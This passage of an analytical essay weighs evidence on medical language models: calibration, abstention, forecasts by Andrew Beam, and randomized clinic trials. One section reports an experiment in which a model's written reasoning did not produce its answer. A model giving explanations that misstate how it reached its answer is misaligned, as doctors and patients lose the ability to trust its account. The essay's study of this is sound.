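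Levine and colleagues also plotted calibration curves, which compare confidence with accuracy directly. They sorted the answers into five bands of confidence and found some miscalibration below 50%, where they had few cases. The curves are better evidence about calibration than the Brier scores, but with only 48 vignettes, the five bands average fewer than ten each.

Sorich and colleagues reran the vignettes with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Together the three models had the correct diagnosis in their top three 98.6% of the time and triaged 92.4% of cases correctly, about as well as the physicians. Their most common triage error was overestimating urgency. By then the vignettes were public, so the newer models may have seen them in training. In a study reported by Pulse, a news site for health professionals, OpenAI's consumer health chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies,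 so short vignettes may also be easier than real use. The rerun did not measure confidence, so it does not show whether calibration improved along with accuracy.

### Beam on hallucination and reliability

In 2023, Beam predicted that hallucination would not be a problem for long, because people were already finding workarounds such as better prompts. He knew how badly language models could fail. He told the Harvard Gazette that a model could invent convincing references, and that many people didn't realize it would "happily make things up". The GPT-3 preprint, posted that February, records an answer that smoking during pregnancy is safe.

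In July 2025 Beam still named hallucination as part of the biggest barrier to frontline use. This does not strictly conflict with his 2023 statement, since he gave no date then, but the earlier statement now looks too hopeful.

Beam also said on NEJM AI Grand Rounds that year that estimating the probability of a disease from its symptoms is largely solved, which is harder to reconcile with the evidence. Taken literally, this is a claim about calibration, because a model that always gives the correct probability is calibrated by definition. The vignette results support the weaker claim that models usually put the right disease at or near the top of the list, which may be all he meant. But the difference matters when a doctor has to decide whether a diagnosis with an estimated probability of 80% justifies a risky treatment.

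### Calibration and abstention in recent models

Researchers still test accuracy far more often than calibration. A scoping review, *Large language models in healthcare*, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration, and that those that did often found models overconfident in wrong answers. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found a correlation of at most 0.12 between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Of the errors it examined, 88% came with high confidence. The share ranged from 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for xAI's Grok, with GPT-4o mini at 94%.

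How well a model's confidence is calibrated depends partly on how researchers obtain it. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested fairly small models on questions about medical images. Asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agreed gave better calibration than asking the model for a number, though it took more computing. This favors the approach of Levine and colleagues, who counted agreement across runs. Rewording the request for a number mostly didn't help, and neither did asking for step-by-step reasoning. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), which also used small models, found that stated confidence did not meaningfully separate right from wrong answers on questions that required several steps of clinical reasoning.

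Overconfidence alone is fairly easy to reduce. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found two open-weight models strongly overconfident on exam questions. Adjusting the temperature, a single number that controls how evenly a model spreads probability across the options, removed most of the calibration error. However, this adjustment lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Letting the models skip the questions they were least sure of helped substantially only with the most accurate model. Conformal sets contained the right answer at the intended rate, but they were informative only when the model was already accurate. An adjusted model can therefore resemble the first one in the table of three, with well-calibrated confidence that does not help anyone find its errors.

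Getting models to abstain when they should has proved harder. Machcha and colleagues took questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a private question bank, and had an LLM delete details needed to reach the answer. They also added an option to abstain. Human annotators judged that abstaining was the right choice on 78% of the altered questions they reviewed. The model being tested abstained on only 13% of the questions where it should have. When it did abstain, it was right 71% of the time.

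Machcha and colleagues take the 71% as a sign that the model rarely abstains without need. But abstaining at random would have been right 78% of the time on these questions, so the model's choices were no better than chance. The sample was probably small as well, since all three percentages fit a set of 49 questions in which 38 called for abstention and the model abstained on seven, five of them correctly.

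Across the wider set of models, larger size and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. The Qwen models abstained slightly less often with "thinking" mode on. Offering the option to abstain raised the models' measured uncertainty more than deleting the crucial details did, which suggests that they respond more to a question's format than to missing information.

Benchmarks may be part of the reason models guess instead of abstaining. Machcha and colleagues point out that the leading medical benchmarks, including MedQA, score only accuracy. An abstention is then penalized as much as a wrong answer (α = 1 in the 2021 paper's terms), so a model loses nothing by guessing. Training that rewards only correct answers would also teach models to guess.

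Most of these studies used small or older models, so the strongest current models may do better. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compared newer ones on mouth diseases, and Gemini Pro 3's calibration error was a third of Claude Opus 4.7's. This suggests that poor calibration is not inherent to the technology, which fits Beam's 2023 view that such faults are not fundamental. But Gemini rated none of its 200 answers as low-confidence, so a clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would have sent none.

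## Whether patients benefit: clinical evidence and independent testing

### Beam's call for trusted auditors

On NEJM AI Grand Rounds in July 2025, Manrai asked Beam to make the case for staying in academia, which Beam had recently left. Beam cited work on problems with no obvious commercial value, such as theory, and testing whether medical AI benefits patients. He saw "a lot of perverse incentives" for such testing outside universities and wanted "trusted auditors" to establish whether the technology works. He expected the need for such auditors to last because so many products were coming.

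He did not spell out the incentives, but a company obviously profits from a favorable result and can choose which tests to run and publish. Academics have incentives too, and a professor whose career depends on medical AI may not be a neutral judge of it. Earlier in the same interview, Beam called the scientific literature "a record of a debate under varying incentive structures", in which researchers gain by publishing the most charitable version of their findings.

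In 2023 Beam and his co-authors had been more accepting of commercial ties in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, an editorial announcing the launch of *NEJM AI* (Beam, Drazen and colleagues, 2023). (The six authors are listed alphabetically, so Beam's name coming first doesn't show that he led the editorial.) They noted that perhaps only companies could build the largest models, and that often only a handful of developers understood how a model behaved. The journal would therefore accept authors and editors with financial ties, as long as they disclosed them. This is compatible with Beam's later view, since a developer can write about a model that someone else tests, but the editorial did not ask for independent auditors.

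It did ask for rigor similar to that in other areas of medicine. That July, Beam and the journal's other editors wrote in a letter introducing NEJM Group's *AI & Machine Learning in Medicine* (2023) that evidence of safety and effectiveness must come from randomized controlled trials that compare the tool with an established standard.

Beam had argued for trials at least as early as 2021, in a *Lancet Digital Health* paper with Marzyeh Ghassemi and Lauren Oakden-Rayner. The paper criticized explainable AI, methods that produce a reason for a model's output after the fact. One method colors the parts of a scan that most influenced the model. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes a common objection that these heat maps don't show what mattered about the colored area, and that doctors therefore tend to assume the model relied on what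 they noticed themselves.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam wanted developers to test models on as many populations as possible and show that patients' outcomes improve. They used acetaminophen as an analogy, which Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) quotes. Scientists have competing explanations of how the drug works, but numerous randomized trials have shown that it is safe and effective.

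Holm replies that even when a trial shows that a system is usually right, a patient may still lack the reasons she needs to make a choice. If an opaque model recommends a double mastectomy, for example, her doctor can tell her that the model is accurate, but not why it recommends this over a less drastic treatment. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) also defends explanations against their critics.

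Holm's example is a good reason to want explanations, but trials are just as necessary, and an explanation only helps the patient if it is true. LLMs readily explain themselves in fluent prose, which makes it harder to judge whether an explanation is true. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers cut short a model's written reasoning or put errors into it. The final answer often stayed the same, so the stated reasons probably didn't produce it.

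### The lesson of 17P

The preterm-birth drug 17P, which Beam's group studied using insurance records, shows how much evidence this standard can require. A randomized trial published in 2003 gave doctors a good reason to prescribe it. In that trial, 36.3% of the women who received 17P gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those on placebo, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*. The investigators stopped the trial early because the benefit seemed clear.

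The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the branded version, Makena, in 2011 through its accelerated pathway, which lets a company sell a drug while it runs another trial to confirm the benefit (see Center for Evidence-based Policy, 2025). In the second trial, 11.0% of women on the drug and 11.5% of those on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks, which agreed with the analysis by Beam's group.

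The FDA's advisers now had two randomized trials with conflicting results. MDedge reported that they hesitated to remove a standard treatment but voted to do so because there wasn't substantial evidence that it worked. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine still thought it reasonable to give 17P to women at very high risk, like those in the first trial. The FDA withdrew its approval of 17P in 2023, 12 years after granting it.

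So even a randomized trial with a large effect may not settle whether a treatment works, and LLMs in medicine rarely have even one such trial to support them. The Makena case also complicates Beam's argument about incentives, because the manufacturer paid for the trial that led to the drug's withdrawal, though it had every reason to want a different result. The regulator required the trial, and women were randomly assigned to get the drug or not. Such rules may protect a trial's result from bias as well as an independent tester would.

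### Diagnosis and computer use

In the 2025 interview, Beam divided the future of medical AI into automating what doctors already know how to do and doing what nobody can do yet. He put diagnosis, which he considered largely solved, in the first group. He thought the remaining gaps were reliability and acting on the diagnosis, for example by entering orders at a workstation.

Beam expected that once AI could reliably use a mouse and keyboard, "probably like 90%" of the remaining problems in AI would be solved. He thought this would take 10 to 100 times more computing power and guessed that it would happen within a year. He expected many operational tasks in hospitals to then be solved as a by-product, as the licensing exam had been. He thought AI would take longer, five to 10 years, to improve medicine by speeding up science.

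The year ended in July 2026, and it is hard to judge whether the forecast came true. McKinney and colleagues, writing that October, list medical record review among the tasks that AI agents now complete, and name four benchmarks for clinical agents. But an agent can request records through a data interface without using a mouse, so a high score on such a benchmark would not show that the forecast was right. In the clinical trials discussed below, the models gave advice and people entered the orders. Beam was right about the direction of progress, but reliable computer use in a working hospital has not yet been shown.

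His claim about diagnosis has stronger support. In a study published in *Science* in 2026, Peter Brodeur and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 models with doctors and older models in six experiments. Five used published vignettes and material from earlier studies. The sixth used unedited records of emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the researchers gave the model the information available at triage, at the end of the emergency visit and after admission. Brodeur told DHI's *AI vs. physicians* (2026) that the model did well at the first two points, and that its results and the doctors' converged as more information came in. The early results are valuable evidence because doctors are most likely to need help when they have the least information.

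*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a *Science* study in which Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians had to gather information on simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

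Beam's claim now looks right if "solved" means better than most doctors at naming a disease from a written case. But MAI-DxO still missed one in five of the typical emergencies. Microsoft also built the system it was reporting on, a situation Beam's auditors are meant to address.

### When patients and doctors use the models

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Researchers soon tested its triage in a *Nature Medicine* study. They gave it written cases and asked it to choose between staying home, making a routine appointment, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and going to the emergency room. The physician Kristen Panthagani summarized the results in *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*, published in You Can Know Things. The chatbot under-triaged about half of the emergencies and recommended an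 appointment in 64.8% of the cases where the patient could safely have stayed home.

The chatbot recognized textbook emergencies such as stroke fairly well. It did worse with the early stages of emergencies such as a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Its response to a case of suicidal thoughts was more worrying. It displayed its crisis message every time when the researchers gave it only the relevant facts, but the message did not appear when they added normal laboratory results.

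One reader of Panthagani's article replied that the model seemed to recognize the right signals but set its threshold for action in the wrong place. This explanation is plausible, and it fits with GPT-3 doing worse at triage than at diagnosis. If it is right, skill at diagnosis does not guarantee safe advice, because a patient in early ketoacidosis who gets the right diagnosis but stays home is still in danger.

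Real patients also have to decide what to type, a step the written cases left out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reports a randomized trial that included this step, with 1,298 people in Britain. Each person read a scenario and decided what might be wrong and what to do. Some could use one of three LLMs, and the rest used whatever they normally would. On their own, the LLMs identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the group without them.

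This is the most direct evidence against Beam's claim that the problem is largely solved even when the model must elicit the symptoms. The models tested were GPT-4o and two others of its generation, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a test that gives the model the whole case cannot detect a failure to elicit symptoms.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through vignettes with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources alone. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. The physicians may have gained so little from GPT-4 because they did not know when to trust it over their own judgment.

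Few evaluations of LLMs in health care have resembled real care. Suhana Bedi and colleagues, who also developed MedHELM, reviewed 519 of these evaluations for *JAMA* and found that only 5% used real patient data. Their review covered studies up to early 2024, so the share may have risen since.

### Trials in real clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest trials in routine care so far, which took place in 16 primary care clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an LLM. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

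The tool used GPT-4o and was built into the electronic record. It read the notes as the clinician typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the clinician could ignore. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days later. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Six family physicians judged the cases without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

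Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the LLM group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. The table gives odds ratios adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the LLM, and a range that includes 1 means the result is consistent with no difference.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
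| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospitalization or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |

Treatment failure was slightly more common with the LLM in the raw figures but less common after adjustment. The likely reason is that the researchers randomized clinicians rather than clinics, so some clinics ended up mostly in one group. One clinic contributed 585 patients to the group without the LLM and 90 to the group with it, while another contributed 24 and 329. Adjusting for this imbalance is sensible, but a result that changes direction after adjustment deserves some caution.

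Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. They designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that offers advice. Their estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They found no safety problem, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

The notes clearly improved, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, compared with about four cents for running the LLM. An earlier study, which OpenAI took part in, tested an almost identical tool over 40,000 visits to the same clinics and found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The newer trial did not demonstrate that patients were healthier, though these findings might reasonably have led someone to expect it.

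One reason may be that clinicians often did not follow the advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red warning and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but clinicians fully followed it in only 19.5%. The panel judged the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases.

An LLM that could enter its own orders, as Beam foresees, would remove this obstacle but also the safeguard of clinician review. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Reviewers found actively harmful LLM recommendations in 115 of them. Clinicians kept the harmful advice out of the final notes in 48 of those records but let it through in the other 67. Without their review, it would presumably have gone through in all 115. The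 LLM also led clinicians to entirely remove a risk present in the first drafts of 118 records, so its help and its harm were about equally common, though the counts don't show how serious each case was.

### Whether trials are too slow

Agweyu and colleagues published their results in June 2026, when GPT-4o was two years old and much stronger models had replaced it. They call their findings a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to reason better. The main objection to Beam's standard of evidence is that if models improve every few months and a trial takes years, the trial's results will always be for a product that no one would choose any more.

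The Kenyan trial took less time than this suggests. It enrolled its patients in 12 weeks and followed each for two weeks. The results were published more than 10 months after that, so faster analysis and reporting would have removed most of the delay.

McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a locked version of a model, so that readers know which version the result applies to. They also point to staged testing, in which researchers start with past records, then run the model alongside real care without showing anyone its output, and only then run a randomized trial. A hospital could put each new version through the early stages fairly quickly and save a new trial for changes that might alter what clinicians do. Error Statistics also quotes a 2021 *Science* article by Boris Babic and colleagues, who would likewise concentrate clinical trials on higher-risk devices.

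Trial advocates can also point out that a better model may not fix the problems trials have exposed, such as patients leaving out symptoms and clinicians ignoring good advice. A more capable model might get better answers from patients or persuade more doctors, but it might also persuade them when it is wrong, and its score on written cases will not show which will happen. Brodeur, whose study is among the best evidence for the models' ability, draws the same conclusion and wants doctors to start using them in prospective trials.

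The size of the trials is a harder problem than their speed. Simulations based on the Kenyan results suggested that detecting a modest change in hospitalizations or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Trials need far fewer people if they measure something closer to the model's output. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, and Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, both ran randomized trials focused on diagnosis. Such trials can more easily be finished before the models they test are outdated, but they don't show whether patients benefit, which is Beam's question.
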